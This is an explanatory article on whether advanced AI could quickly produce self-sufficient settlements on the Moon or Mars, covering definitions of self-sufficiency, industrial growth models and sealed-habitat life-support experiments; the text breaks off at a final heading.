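# How long self-sufficient off-world settlements would take, even with advanced AI

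## What would make an off-world settlement self-sufficient?

An off-world settlement is a community that lives permanently on the Moon, on Mars or in a large habitat in open space. None exists yet. The Apollo astronauts of 1969 to 1972 stayed on the Moon for about three days at most, and the crews who have occupied the International Space Station since 2000 depend on food and spare parts sent up from Earth, about 400 kilometres below. Plans for permanent settlements go back decades. More recently, some people have hoped that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all the thinking work that skilled people do, could carry out such a plan within years.

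How reasonable that hope is depends on what counts as success. Keeping a few people alive with regular shipments is much easier than founding a society that doesn't need them. A settlement is self-sufficient, in the strict sense, if its people and industry could survive and renew themselves indefinitely if all deliveries from Earth stopped.

Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, has used much the same test for years. At a conference in 2020, as Inverse's *SpaceX Mars city* reported, he said the "acid test" was whether Mars would die out if the ships stopped coming for any reason. In a later talk, published as a transcript by kyiv.news (2025), he went slightly further and said Mars should keep growing without the ships. The test only requires a settlement to maintain itself, though growth would be welcome.

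A self-sufficient settlement has to sustain itself in two respects, the first of which is its population. A crew of sixty-year-olds with perfect factories would still eventually die out. Without children, a settlement needs an endless stream of new immigrants, according to *SPACE BASICS*, a series from the National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for space settlement.

The other is industry, for which Handmer (2018), in *How To Industrialize Mars*, gives the most exact statement. A city must be able to keep rebuilding every component it uses from local raw materials, at least as fast as the components break down. Handmer distinguishes this from being able to make any one part, since a thousand people could make almost any single part given enough time. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a settlement has 200 spare pumps, loses 50 pumps a year and can build 40. Its spares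 would cover the shortfall of ten a year for twenty years, and then it would run short of pumps.

Such a demanding test makes sense because many advocates want a settlement as insurance against an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Handmer compares it to backing up the biosphere on another planet. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, sets out the moral case. Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, or ten million centuries. With ten billion people per century, and only a 1% chance that civilisation lasts that long, the expected number of future people is 10<sup>15</sup>. Lowering the risk of extinction even a little with a second home would then be worth a great deal. (Philosophers who see no loss in a person never being born put the stakes far lower, though not at zero.)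 Gottlieb also records the opposing view, that spreading into space would itself bring catastrophe or suffering on an enormous scale, and does not try to settle the dispute. Whichever side is right, a settlement that still needs deliveries from Earth would only postpone an existential catastrophe, even one that a distant settlement could otherwise protect against.

### Four stages on the way

The path from a first landing to independence has roughly four stages. At a *visited outpost*, crews come to work for a time and bring nearly everything they need. A *permanently resupplied base* is always occupied but still depends on deliveries. A *growing settlement* makes a rising share of its own goods and may raise its own children, but still imports what it cannot make. An *independent settlement* passes the stopped-deliveries test.

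In the 1980s, NASA planners Duke, Mendell and Roberts described similar stages for the Moon. The first was an outpost "totally resupplied from Earth", followed by a permanently occupied base with pilot plants for processing lunar rock. Lunar materials would make up 90% of the power station at the advanced base that came next, and 100% at the self-sufficient colony after that.

They also estimated how this would affect freight. At first, rockets would have to lift about seven kilograms into low Earth orbit for every kilogram landed on the Moon. Making oxygen for rocket propellant on the Moon would halve that, and making heat shields there would bring the ratio close to one to one. This would make a base cheaper to supply, but not independent of Earth. Even at the point marked as self-sufficiency on their chart, the base would still receive trace minerals and replacement crews from Earth, so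 by the strict test it would count as a growing settlement, however small the cargo.

Current plans stop well short of self-sufficiency. In March 2026, NASA set out three phases for a Moon Base, starting with robotic deliveries, then recurring visits by astronauts, then a permanently occupied base. NASA's own description, *Moon Base* (Baird, 2026), gives the aim as an enduring human presence, with science and preparation for missions farther out. A NASA official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NASA rolled out plans for three unmanned moon base missions* expected about four tonnes of cargo in the first phase, 60 in the second and 150 in the third. Scientific American's *NASA unveils ambitious new moon base plans*, which covered the March announcement, gave 2036 as the date for permanent occupation, while ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* gave 2032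 in July 2026. Duke and his colleagues had thought permanent occupation possible in 2007.

### How people could mistake a base for a city

Esperanza, an Argentine base in Antarctica, looks like a town but is not self-sufficient. Families live there all year, supported mainly by tourism. *Space settlement* (Skran, 2019) grants that the base may cover its own costs and is arguably a settlement. But it could not survive without large imports and a steady supply of tourists. Trade income would not help a settlement once the ships stopped, because it would have nobody left to trade with.

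Size is also a poor guide. The National Space Society's *What is a Space Settlement?* argues that population, whether 500, 10,000 or a million, does not really decide when a base becomes a settlement, and gives the example of McMurdo Station, the largest research base in Antarctica. Handmer estimates that the International Space Station or an Antarctic base would last about a year if cut off, and some nuclear submarines perhaps five. Food isn't the only limit. Even if an aircraft carrier were stocked to stay at sea for as long as possible, he suggests, rust and cracking would break up the hull within the lifetime of the first crew.

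A settlement whose machines pass the test can still fail it if its population does not replace itself. Skran imagines a large scientific base where robots and 3D printers make practically everything, but the staff serve fixed terms and then go home. Handmer's plan for Mars has a milder form of this problem. Nearly all of the city's growth comes from trained adults arriving from Earth, because children cannot grow up fast enough to double a population every two years. Such a city could reach full industrial independence before it had shown that it could replace its own people.

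A settlement may be most at risk while it is growing. Handmer expects "a dangerous decade or three" in which the city is too small to support itself and too large to evacuate, even though its streets and workshops would already make it look like a success.

### Two kinds of closure

Engineers describe a settlement's progress toward self-sufficiency with two different percentages that are easy to confuse. *Loop closure* is the share of the air, water and food a crew uses that its life-support system regenerates from waste. *Industrial closure* is the share of a settlement's equipment that it can make from local materials, measured by mass unless stated otherwise.

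*Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* (Ellery, 2021) gives a person's daily consumption as about 641 grams of dry food, 3,216 grams of water and 806 grams of oxygen, excluding water for washing. A base that regenerates all its water and oxygen but none of its food therefore has a loop closure of 86% by mass. Its industrial closure is still zero if every pump and filter came from Earth. When deliveries stop, a crew of ten can drink and breathe until the spares run out, but they will probably run out of food first, because they need 2.3 tonnes of dry food a year from Earth.

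Suppose the same ten people have a mine and a furnace. They use local rock to make their walls, tanks and pipes, which are 90% of their equipment by mass, so industrial closure is 90%. Loop closure is zero because they dump their waste, melt fresh ice for water, extract oxygen from minerals and eat imported food. They would still starve if food shipments stopped.

Melting ice and extracting oxygen are examples of *local resource use*, which means making water, oxygen, fuel, metals and other goods from materials found on site. One way to extract oxygen starts with ilmenite, a mineral of iron, titanium and oxygen that is common in parts of the Moon. Hot hydrogen reacts with oxygen in the mineral to form water, leaving iron and titanium dioxide. An electric current then splits the water into oxygen for breathing and hydrogen that can be reused.

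Local resource use and recycling can substitute for each other. A settlement beside a thick ice sheet can waste water, while one with no nitrogen nearby must recover almost every gram of it. Ellery points out that recycling works best for water and oxygen, the two necessities the Moon can supply, but is least developed for carbon, nitrogen and the other elements of living things, which the Moon mostly lacks or which are hard to extract there.

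### The Moon, Mars and open space

In the 1970s, the physicist Gerard O'Neill popularized an alternative to settling the Moon or Mars, which was to build enormous habitats in open space that spin so that their inhabitants feel weight. He imagined making them from lunar or asteroid material, with up to ten million people in each.

| | Moon | Mars | Rotating orbital habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time from Earth | About 3 days | About 4 to 9 months | Days, if it orbits at about the Moon's distance |
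| Gravity | One-sixth of Earth's | 38% of Earth's | Up to Earth's, from spin |
| Sunlight and night | Full strength; nights of about 14 Earth days, though some polar heights get light for most of the year | About 43% of the strength at Earth, less in dust storms; nights of about 12 hours | Full strength, nearly without a break |
| Atmosphere | Practically none | Under 1% of Earth's pressure, mostly carbon dioxide | None outside |
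| Water | Ice near the poles, in uncertain and perhaps small amounts | Large deposits of ice | None; must come from elsewhere |
| Carbon and nitrogen | Very scarce | Carbon plentiful in the air; nitrogen about 3% of it | None; must come from elsewhere |

The Moon's great advantage is that it is close enough for help or a spare part to arrive within days. Practical flights to Mars leave only about every 26 months, and the trip would take an average of 115 days by Musk's estimate (Fortune, 2017), which is at the fast end. But the test assumes that no ship is coming, so being close doesn't help a settlement pass it, and the result depends on the lower rows of the table.

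Water is the most worrying of them for the Moon. In 2009 NASA crashed a spent rocket stage into a dark polar crater, and the plume contained about 5.6% water, give or take 2.9 points. The total amount of ice at the poles is much less certain. Physics World described a steep downward revision of the estimate, based on a new reconstruction of how the Moon's tilt has changed. Craters that fell into permanent shadow later could have kept less of the Moon's early water.

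McDowell (2026), in *No cities on the Moon*, asked how long a generous billion tonnes would last a city of a million. The arithmetic is simple:

lifetime = water available ÷ (people × yearly use per person × share not recycled)

With no recycling, a billion tonnes of ice would last the city a few years. At 98% recycling, the rate the International Space Station achieves for water, the city would lose one-fiftieth as much, and the ice would last about a century. To last a thousand years, the city would have to recycle about 99.8% or find ten times as much ice. Rabie (2026) notes in *Musk Wants a Self-Growing Moon City in 10 Years*, a report on the study, that the true supply may be 20 to 30 times smaller, which would cut the century to between three and five years.

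These figures imply that each person uses about 1.4 tonnes of water a day. Ellery's figure for drinking, food, washing and flushing is only 29 kilograms, so most of the water presumably goes to farms and industry, and a city that used less could last longer. A village of 1,000 to 10,000 people could manage for several centuries on McDowell's numbers, but not indefinitely, because a loop that is 98% closed still loses water.

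Mars has better raw materials than the Moon. It has ice, and its air supplies carbon and some nitrogen. According to a comparison in Quillette (2026) that favours Mars, the planet was also once warm and wet, so natural processes concentrated its minerals into ores, while the Moon is "just a vast pile of trash rock". That description is overstated, since Ellery describes ways to get metals and ceramics out of common lunar minerals, though they take a good deal of processing. The Quillette comparison also favours Mars for farming, because its thin air stops enough radiation from solar flares for crops to grow in thin-walled greenhouses under sunlight, while lunar crops would need underground rooms and electric lamps.

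An orbital habitat offers the best gravity and the steadiest sunlight but has no raw materials. It could be independent of Earth only with supplies from mines on the Moon or the asteroids, so the test of self-sufficiency would have to include those mines and the ships that carry the supplies.

Which destination would become self-sufficient first remains uncertain. SpaceX now puts a lunar city ahead of Mars, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*. Handmer began his book convinced that Mars's raw materials made it the easiest place to industrialise, but became less sure as he wrote. He suspects the whole job is so large that any head start either world provides may make little difference.

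## Why do some people expect advanced AI to make it quick?

Elon Musk has greatly shortened his estimates of how long a settlement would take over the past ten years. In 2016 he said a self-sustaining civilisation on Mars would take 40 to 100 years from the first ship. By September 2025 he thought it was possible in 30. On 8 February 2026 he announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he said it might achieve in under ten years, while Mars would take more than 20.

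Schneid (2026), in *Elon Musk Postpones Mars Plans in Favor of Building “Moon City”*, compares the announcement with Musk's earlier predictions. In 2016 he expected the first human mission to Mars in 2024. In December 2020 he was "highly confident" of a landing by 2026. In March 2025 he thought 2031 was more likely, so over eight and a half years the expected wait had fallen from eight years to six. A city could also meet the new "self-growing" target while still importing its computer chips and medicines, but it would then fail the stopped-deliveries test.

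Musk said he preferred the Moon because ships can leave every ten days and arrive in two, so engineers could correct their mistakes much faster than on Mars. In August, on SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company, he told investors, "We're going to build the factories on the moon," and said robots would help (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*). *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac, 2026) also quotes him promising that it would happen "faster than you think". A construction scientist whom Kovac interviewed found the idea reasonable, because satellites need less fuel to leave the Moon than to leave Earth. But those factories would make satellites for export, and could succeed completely without anyone growing food there.

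The start-up Cosmic Robotics has a plan that is closer to a settlement. Le360's *Space robotics startup targets autonomous Mars city construction in the 2030s* (2026) describes its aim of starting a Martian city of about 10,000 people as early as 2033, with robots doing much of the building, manufacturing, farming and repair. The company calls this goal highly ambitious. Other estimates of the population a self-sufficient settlement needs run up to a million, so each of the 10,000 might have to do the work of a hundred people. On Earth, the company's first robot has doubled the productivity of crews building solar farms.

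Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, expects much broader changes. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent "truly sci-fi technologies" a year or two after getting to work. Her examples are near-light-speed spacecraft and molecular nanotechnology, which means machines that build things at the scale of molecules. She doesn't mention settlements in that passage, but such spacecraft could easily reach Mars.

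Her timeline starts when AI can do the inventing, and some forecasters now think that is close. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts. All of the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless AI companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would more than satisfy the definition of AGI.

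Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI causes most of the speed-up. The forecast is recent, though. Less than three months earlier, even the author who expected superhuman researchers soonest gave them only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If the new dates are correct and Cotra is also right, the radical technologies would come by about 2029, well within Musk's ten years.

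### Five premises

Getting from such AI to a self-sufficient settlement takes an argument with five premises:

1. AI can replace human labour, physical as well as mental.
2. Industry that no longer needs workers can then multiply fast.
3. It can multiply fast away from Earth too.
4. People can live and raise children in what it builds.
5. The result outlasts whatever destroys human life on Earth.

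The argument needs all five premises, but few people who expect a quick settlement state them all. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. A premise can also come true more slowly than expected, in which case a settlement would still be possible but would take longer.

Epoch AI, a research group, divides Cotra's claim in a similar way. It finds it quite plausible that AI that automates AI research would soon surpass human experts. It is less sure that enough brilliant AI workers could then build any given technology within a couple of years, because that depends on how hard the technology is, and almost nobody has worked this out. Epoch AI proposes that researchers pick one technology, state their assumptions about the AI, and estimate how long the technology would take to build. It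 knows of one public example, a study of energy production by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. That study belongs to a series on how fast an automated economy on Earth could grow, and the series is the best evidence so far on the second premise.

### Brains and bodies

AGI by definition covers only thinking work, but mines, factories and building sites also need physical work. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a milestone that includes both. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself and building the chips, power plants, mines and robots it needs after every human had died. This is close to the stopped-deliveries test, but it removes all humans instead of the supply ships. She thought such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

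Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that robots would follow soon after AGI. Some remote jobs already demand real-time control and a feel for how objects move, so an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a machine. The machines have been good enough for decades. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also used remote control to perform surgery and build undersea structures. Because these machines needed a skilled human operator, they were worthwhile only where a person couldn't go.

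Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, expects a much longer wait. When Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, debated her milestone, he gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never comes. He made three main points:

- Human hands are full of touch sensors, and robots still struggle to pick things up without crushing them.
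- A robot that goes back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out isn't worth having, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.
- Much industrial knowledge exists only in people's heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

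He also pointed to small delivery robots that worked well on a university campus six years earlier and have still not spread everywhere.

Cotra replied that the main thing robots lack is good AI to control them, which AI companies are working on anyway. Companies would train AI on knowledge that isn't written down because it would be profitable, and a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

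The slow spread of delivery robots is weak evidence about a world with AGI, because they were a low-margin business and their software was far from general. Lee's point about repair is harder to answer. Better control won't stop a motor from wearing out. A better design might, but someone has to run it for years to find out. Repair also matters more for a settlement than for Cotra's milestone, because a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is a nuisance on Earth but nearly useless on Mars unless the factory is there too.

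On Earth, human workers could do the physical work that robots can't do yet. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers, who wear sensors such as phones with cameras and microphones and get advice in real time. It estimates that physical output would rise about tenfold, by multiplying rough gains of twofold from better individual work, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. The second stage is robot factories, and the third is nanotechnology. A lunar settlement would have to skip all or nearly all of the first stage, because the Moon has no spare workers to direct.

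### A factory that makes factories

If the robots work, the speed of growth depends on the *doubling time*, which is how long a stock of equipment takes to produce a second stock of equal size while also replacing what wears out.

Forethought estimates it by treating US manufacturing as one enormous factory. In 2022 this factory had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines and produced about $2.6 trillion of value. Simple division says it would take two years to produce its own worth. But new machines can start making machines before the two years are up, so the growth compounds:

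growth rate = (yearly output ÷ equipment) − share of equipment that wears out each year

doubling time = 0.69 ÷ growth rate

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If equipment takes half a year to start work, the stock grows in the meantime, so each delivery adds proportionally less. At a growth rate *g*, this delay multiplies the output term by *e*<sup>−*g*/2</sup>, and *g* has to satisfy the equation with that factor included. The table starts from Forethought's two figures and adds one assumption at a time. The figures for wear, delay, running hours and consumption are round numbers for illustration.

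| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All output becomes working equipment at once | 0.48 | 1.4 years |
| 8% of the equipment wears out each year | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| New equipment takes six months to start work | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| Machines run twice as many hours | 0.62 | 1.1 years |
| People consume half the output | 0.33 | 2.1 years |

No single assumption completely changes Forethought's estimate, but its adjustments for running day and night, the cost of labour and better management by AI together bring the estimate to about a year or less.

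As a check, it also estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would take five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because fast growth also requires new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. It then shortens the estimate to allow for cheap AI labour in making the robots, and again gets about a year.

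Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If it took three doublings, the first three would last a year each, the next three six months each, and the next three about three months each. The total would stay under six years no matter how many doublings followed. If the growth rate took five doublings to double, the total would stay under ten years.

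This estimate applies learning curves from chemicals, hardware and energy to factories that nobody has built. To find a limit, Forethought looks at how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it concludes that doubling could eventually take days or weeks. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence. Fruit flies show that fast copying is physically possible, but a factory copying itself would also have to make machine tools such as lathes. Forethought presents the whole estimate as a rough note.

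### Counting the whole supply chain

Treating US manufacturing as one factory ignores that it also makes goods like shoes and sofas, which aren't used to build factories, and that it buys electricity and ore from other industries that would have to grow alongside it. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of Binder's 2026 series, accounts for this by using the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Binder uses a 2017 version with 398 sectors and adds data on how much equipment each sector needs and how quickly that equipment wears out.

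For each product, the calculation balances supply against three uses. For machinery, with no consumption or foreign trade, it looks like this:

output = machinery that goes into other products + machinery that replaces worn-out stock + growth rate × machinery in place

Each sector has one such equation. The economy's maximum rate of self-reproduction, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate, is the highest rate at which all sectors can grow together while every equation holds. Binder assumes full automation but otherwise the production methods of 2017, then adds costs one by one.

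| Cost added | Doubling time, plants staffed round the clock | Doubling time, plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.82 years | 0.50 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 0.88 years | 0.55 years |
| Mining needs twice the equipment | 0.99 years | 0.58 years |
| Buildings and equipment arrive late | 1.2 years | 0.73 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

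Robots are a minor cost. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would rise only to 1.5 years with round-the-clock staffing.

Delays matter more. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders add materials throughout a project, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years to build today, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. With these delays, the economy would double every 1.2 years if plants stop for ordinary maintenance, and every nine months if they never stop. Binder expects the actual doubling time to fall between these two figures, before accounting for consumption.

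The allowance for raw materials seems to favor the fast-growth case. Metals are a small problem, because mining takes a small share of total output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Fuel is a larger problem, because equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal instead would severely damage the climate. The doubled mining cost in the table is supposed to cover the switch to other energy too. But Binder's separate calculation for a fully electric economy running on solar panels and batteries gives a doubling time of about 1.5 years, before accounting for delays or consumption. That figure is more useful for a settlement, since the Moon and Mars have no oil or coal.

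Nobody has seen an economy grow this way, so the result is a calculation that combines existing equipment with hypothetical workers. Within that limit, it is fairly solid. The data describe working industries, tables from other rich countries give similar answers, and a large error in any one cost other than energy changes the doubling time by months rather than decades.

### From today's economy to a faster one

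In Binder's calculation, machinery makes up 17% of the fastest-growing economy's output and construction nearly 20%, compared with about 1% and 5% of US output today. Today's factories can't simply start doubling every year, because too few of them make the things that factories need.

In the second part, Binder therefore models the changeover across 71 sectors, with consumption never falling below today's level. Electricity is the slowest essential sector to expand because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. It doubles in about four years and, according to Binder's summary, doubles again in another two. By then the mix of industries has mostly adjusted, and growth approaches the maximum rate. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

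If full automation began at the end of 2027, electricity output would double by the end of 2031 and again by the end of 2033, about two years before the end of Musk's ten years. Earth would then have plenty of cheap rockets, robots and solar panels to send. But the model starts when robots can already do every job in every industry, so each year between AGI and such robots would delay these dates by a year.

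Better choices of production method could shorten later doublings. In the third part, Binder considers removing things that only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. He also considers bringing average factories closer to the best ones and building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, which makes sense if the economy will have doubled several times before they fail. Finally, he looks at returning to older production methods. Since 1947, American industry has mostly saved labour by adding machines, so once labour is cheap, a steel mill with fifty workers can be a better choice than a modern one with five workers and far more equipment.

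Together these changes bring the maximum rate to between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months before consumption. Binder is confident about the offices but less so about the rest, particularly how much cheaper the machines could become. Machines with short lives would also give a settlement less time to learn to replace them if deliveries stopped.

In the fourth part, Binder looks for a physical limit. An energy system can't multiply faster than it generates the energy needed to build another like it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, it needs ten days to generate enough energy for a second panel, so output can't grow by more than a tenth per day. Ordinary silicon panels need about a year, largely because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder designs a minimal system to last one year, using thin perovskite solar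 cells, a newer type not yet in large-scale production. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, it would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days.

Binder's designs have doubling times of about ten days to a month once he includes the energy needed for the factories and the delays in the supply chain. The economy could grow that fast if energy were the only limit. Robots, vehicles and computer chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they might well be slower. Forethought reached a similar estimate of days or weeks from how quickly flies and rats multiply, but neither estimate shows that a complete industrial economy could copy itself that quickly.

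### The tasks that are hardest to automate

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) explains how growth could stay slow even with very good machines. In its model, production needs many different tasks, and more of one can't make up for a shortage of another, just as a car plant can't make up for missing brakes with extra engines. The scarcest tasks are "weak links" that limit total output.

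They calculate what would happen if AI did all of today's cognitive work, about a third of the economy by value, with infinite productivity:

gain in output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

Here *s* is the share of the economy that becomes infinitely productive, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With *s* at one third and σ at 0.3, their preferred value, output rises by 18% in the paper. With σ at 0.75 it would more than triple, so the result depends heavily on σ, which is difficult to measure.

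Jones and Tonetti then use the history of automation in the United States since 1950 to simulate the coming decades. If AI continues the past pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and explodes around 2060, but only if machines eventually take over the last human tasks. If people keep doing 3% of tasks forever, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic".

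Binder replies that workers can switch tasks. If people must still do one task in 20, everyone released from the other 19 can move to that one, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short again. The 18% figure leaves this out because it holds the amount of work on the remaining tasks fixed. By the same method, output would rise only 3.6-fold even if 95% of the economy became infinitely productive. Moving the released workers accounts for much of the gap between the two answers.

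The long-run simulations do let workers move, but growth is still slow in the first of them because of the assumed pace of automation, which follows the history of either the whole economy or computers. Neither case includes an AI that can do nearly all skilled thinking work by 2028 and then learns to run robots. Jones and Tonetti therefore mostly accept the second premise. Growth also explodes in their model once machines can do every task, and the disagreement is about whether and when the first premise comes true. Binder, who argues the other side, similarly says that a forecast of slow growth is in effect a forecast that full automation won't happen.

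The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti study GDP, which includes services such as care homes, kindergartens and professional sport, while Binder counts physical output. Robots can keep building more robots even when there is a shortage of childcare workers. Physical output is the better measure for a settlement, at least until it has children to care for.

Binder is less convincing about ordinary delay. He concedes that companies will need time to adopt the technology and that regulation will slow it, but says a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. A few years matter a good deal, though, to anyone who expects AGI in 2027 and a lunar city by 2036. He adds that a complete ban would fail, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. That is a reason to expect the boom eventually,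 but not necessarily within ten years.

His answer to the weak-link problem would also work much better on Earth than on the Moon. On Earth, billions of people would be available to do a twentieth of the work. A settlement of 10,000 has only its own residents, many of them children or specialists in something else. If its robots can't repair one kind of valve, someone there has to know how, or a replacement has to come from Earth.

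## How completely have sealed habitats recycled air, water and food?

However fast robots can build a settlement, its residents will need air, water and food. Since the 1960s, researchers have sealed people into habitats on Earth to measure how much of these the habitats could recycle. Some habitats used *physico-chemical life support*, which renews air and water with machines and chemical reactions, as on the International Space Station. Others used *bioregenerative life support*, in which plants, algae or microbes renew the air and water and can also supply food. The highest loop closure (the share of material recycled) in a long experiment of this kind is 98.2%, achieved in Beijing in 2018, but most of the material counted is water.

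### Three winters in Krasnoyarsk

In 1965, Soviet scientists in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk connected BIOS-1, a sealed chamber for one person, to 18 litres of the green alga *Chlorella* under bright lamps. The algae took up the carbon dioxide the person breathed out and gave off oxygen. This covered about 20% of the mass of air, water and food a person needs, so the system was about 20% closed (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, *Bios-3*, 1997). By 1968 the team was also recycling water, and closure rose to between 80% and 85%, though the person's diet hardly changed.

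*Chlorella* contains almost no carbohydrate and is hard to make edible, so the team turned to ordinary crops. BIOS-3, built in 1972, was an underground steel box of 315 cubic metres, divided into living quarters and three rooms for plants or algae. The main crops were wheat and chufa, a sedge with edible tubers. Three crews lived in it, each starting in early winter, when fewer germs could get in from outside:

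- In 1972–73, three people stayed for six months. For the first two months, two rooms of plants supplied their oxygen and about a fifth of their calories. Algae then took over from one of the rooms.
- In 1976–77, three people stayed for four months to test food production, though one left early.
- In 1983–84, two people stayed for five months with 63 square metres of crops.

*Creation of Closed Ecological Life Support Systems* (Gitelson and Lisovsky, 2008) puts regeneration at 100% for air and water and 93% for food. But in *Human Functions in a Biological Life Support System* (Gitelson and Okladnikov, 1997), the 93% covers only the plant part of the diet. Meat and other animal foods came from storage. During a 90-day period with three people, only 48% of the whole diet by dry weight was regenerated.

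### NASA stops and China carries on

NASA ran the Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project from 1995 to 1997. *Biologically-Based and Physiochemical Life Support and In Situ Resource Utilization* describes the first phase, in which a wheat crop supplied one person with oxygen and removed the carbon dioxide for 15 days. Operators could speed up or slow down photosynthesis by changing the light and the carbon dioxide supply. Four people then spent 30 days in a closed chamber. The longest test kept four people inside for 91 days. Wheat renewed about a quarter of their air and machines renewed the rest, but nearly all the food came from outside.

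NASA planned a larger facility, BIO-Plex, to combine all of this, but never finished it. China drew on NASA's published plans and continued the work, according to *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics*, an August 2025 review.

The best-known Chinese habitat is Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing. Three people lived in it for 105 days in 2014, and the university gives the closure as 97%. After an upgrade, it had a volume of 500 cubic metres and a floor area of 160 square metres. Two crews of four then took turns living in it for 370 days, from May 2017 to May 2018, in shifts of 60, 200 and 110 days according to *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support* (Yang, Fu and Liu, 2022).

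The crews grew 35 kinds of plants on 120 square metres. The plants renewed the air and gave off water vapour, which condensers collected and filters purified for drinking. A still recovered water and nitrogen from urine for use on the crops. Microbes fermented straw and faeces, returning part of the carbon to the air as carbon dioxide for the plants. The crews also raised mealworms on plant waste and ate them for protein.

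*A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the main source for the 98.2%, which it defines as the share of "materials crucial for human survival" that the habitat recycled. It reports recycling rates of 100% for oxygen and water, 99.7% for urine and 67% for solid waste. It also says the crops supplied all the plant-based food the crews needed. The crews ate some food from outside as well, so the habitat produced 83% of their total food by fresh weight and 73% by dry weight.

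The habitat recycled 100% of its oxygen, but its carbon dioxide level varied. The second crew breathed out about 10% more carbon dioxide than the first, and the level rose after the change of shift. Above about 3,000 parts per million, the gas slowed the plants' growth, which made the build-up worse. The operators lowered the level by adjusting the soybeans' hours of light and the activity of the waste fermenter. A small habitat holds little air, so a modest change in the crew can noticeably alter its composition.

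A separate group in Shenzhen kept three men and one woman in six connected cabins for 180 days in 2016. The system regenerated all of the crew's oxygen, about 99% of their water and about 70% of their food, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*. Another count, by dry weight, gives 55% for food. *Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation* reports that the operators ventilated a cabin if its oxygen fell below 19% or its carbon dioxide became too low for the plants. If any of that air came from outdoors rather than from a neighbouring cabin, the air loop was less closed than the oxygen figure implies.

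Europe's MELiSSA programme has taken a slower approach, splitting an ecosystem into separate compartments so that engineers can measure and control each one. According to ESA's *Closed Loop Compartments*, bacteria first break down and liquefy waste. Others remove carbon compounds, and a third group turns the nitrogen into a form plants can use. Photosynthetic bacteria and crops then make food and oxygen for the crew. The programme's pilot plant in Barcelona has used rats in place of a human crew, so MELiSSA has no result comparable to the Chinese ones.

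Recent work has produced more reviews, components and plans than new records. In July 2025 the team behind SAM, a research habitat in Arizona, was still designing the carbon dioxide scrubber that would close its air loop, according to SIMOC's *Fabio, Griffin, and Lucien at ICES 2025 with a poster* (2025). Beihang still describes its 370-day run as the world record and is preparing experiments for a space station and the Moon.

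### What the Space Station still loses

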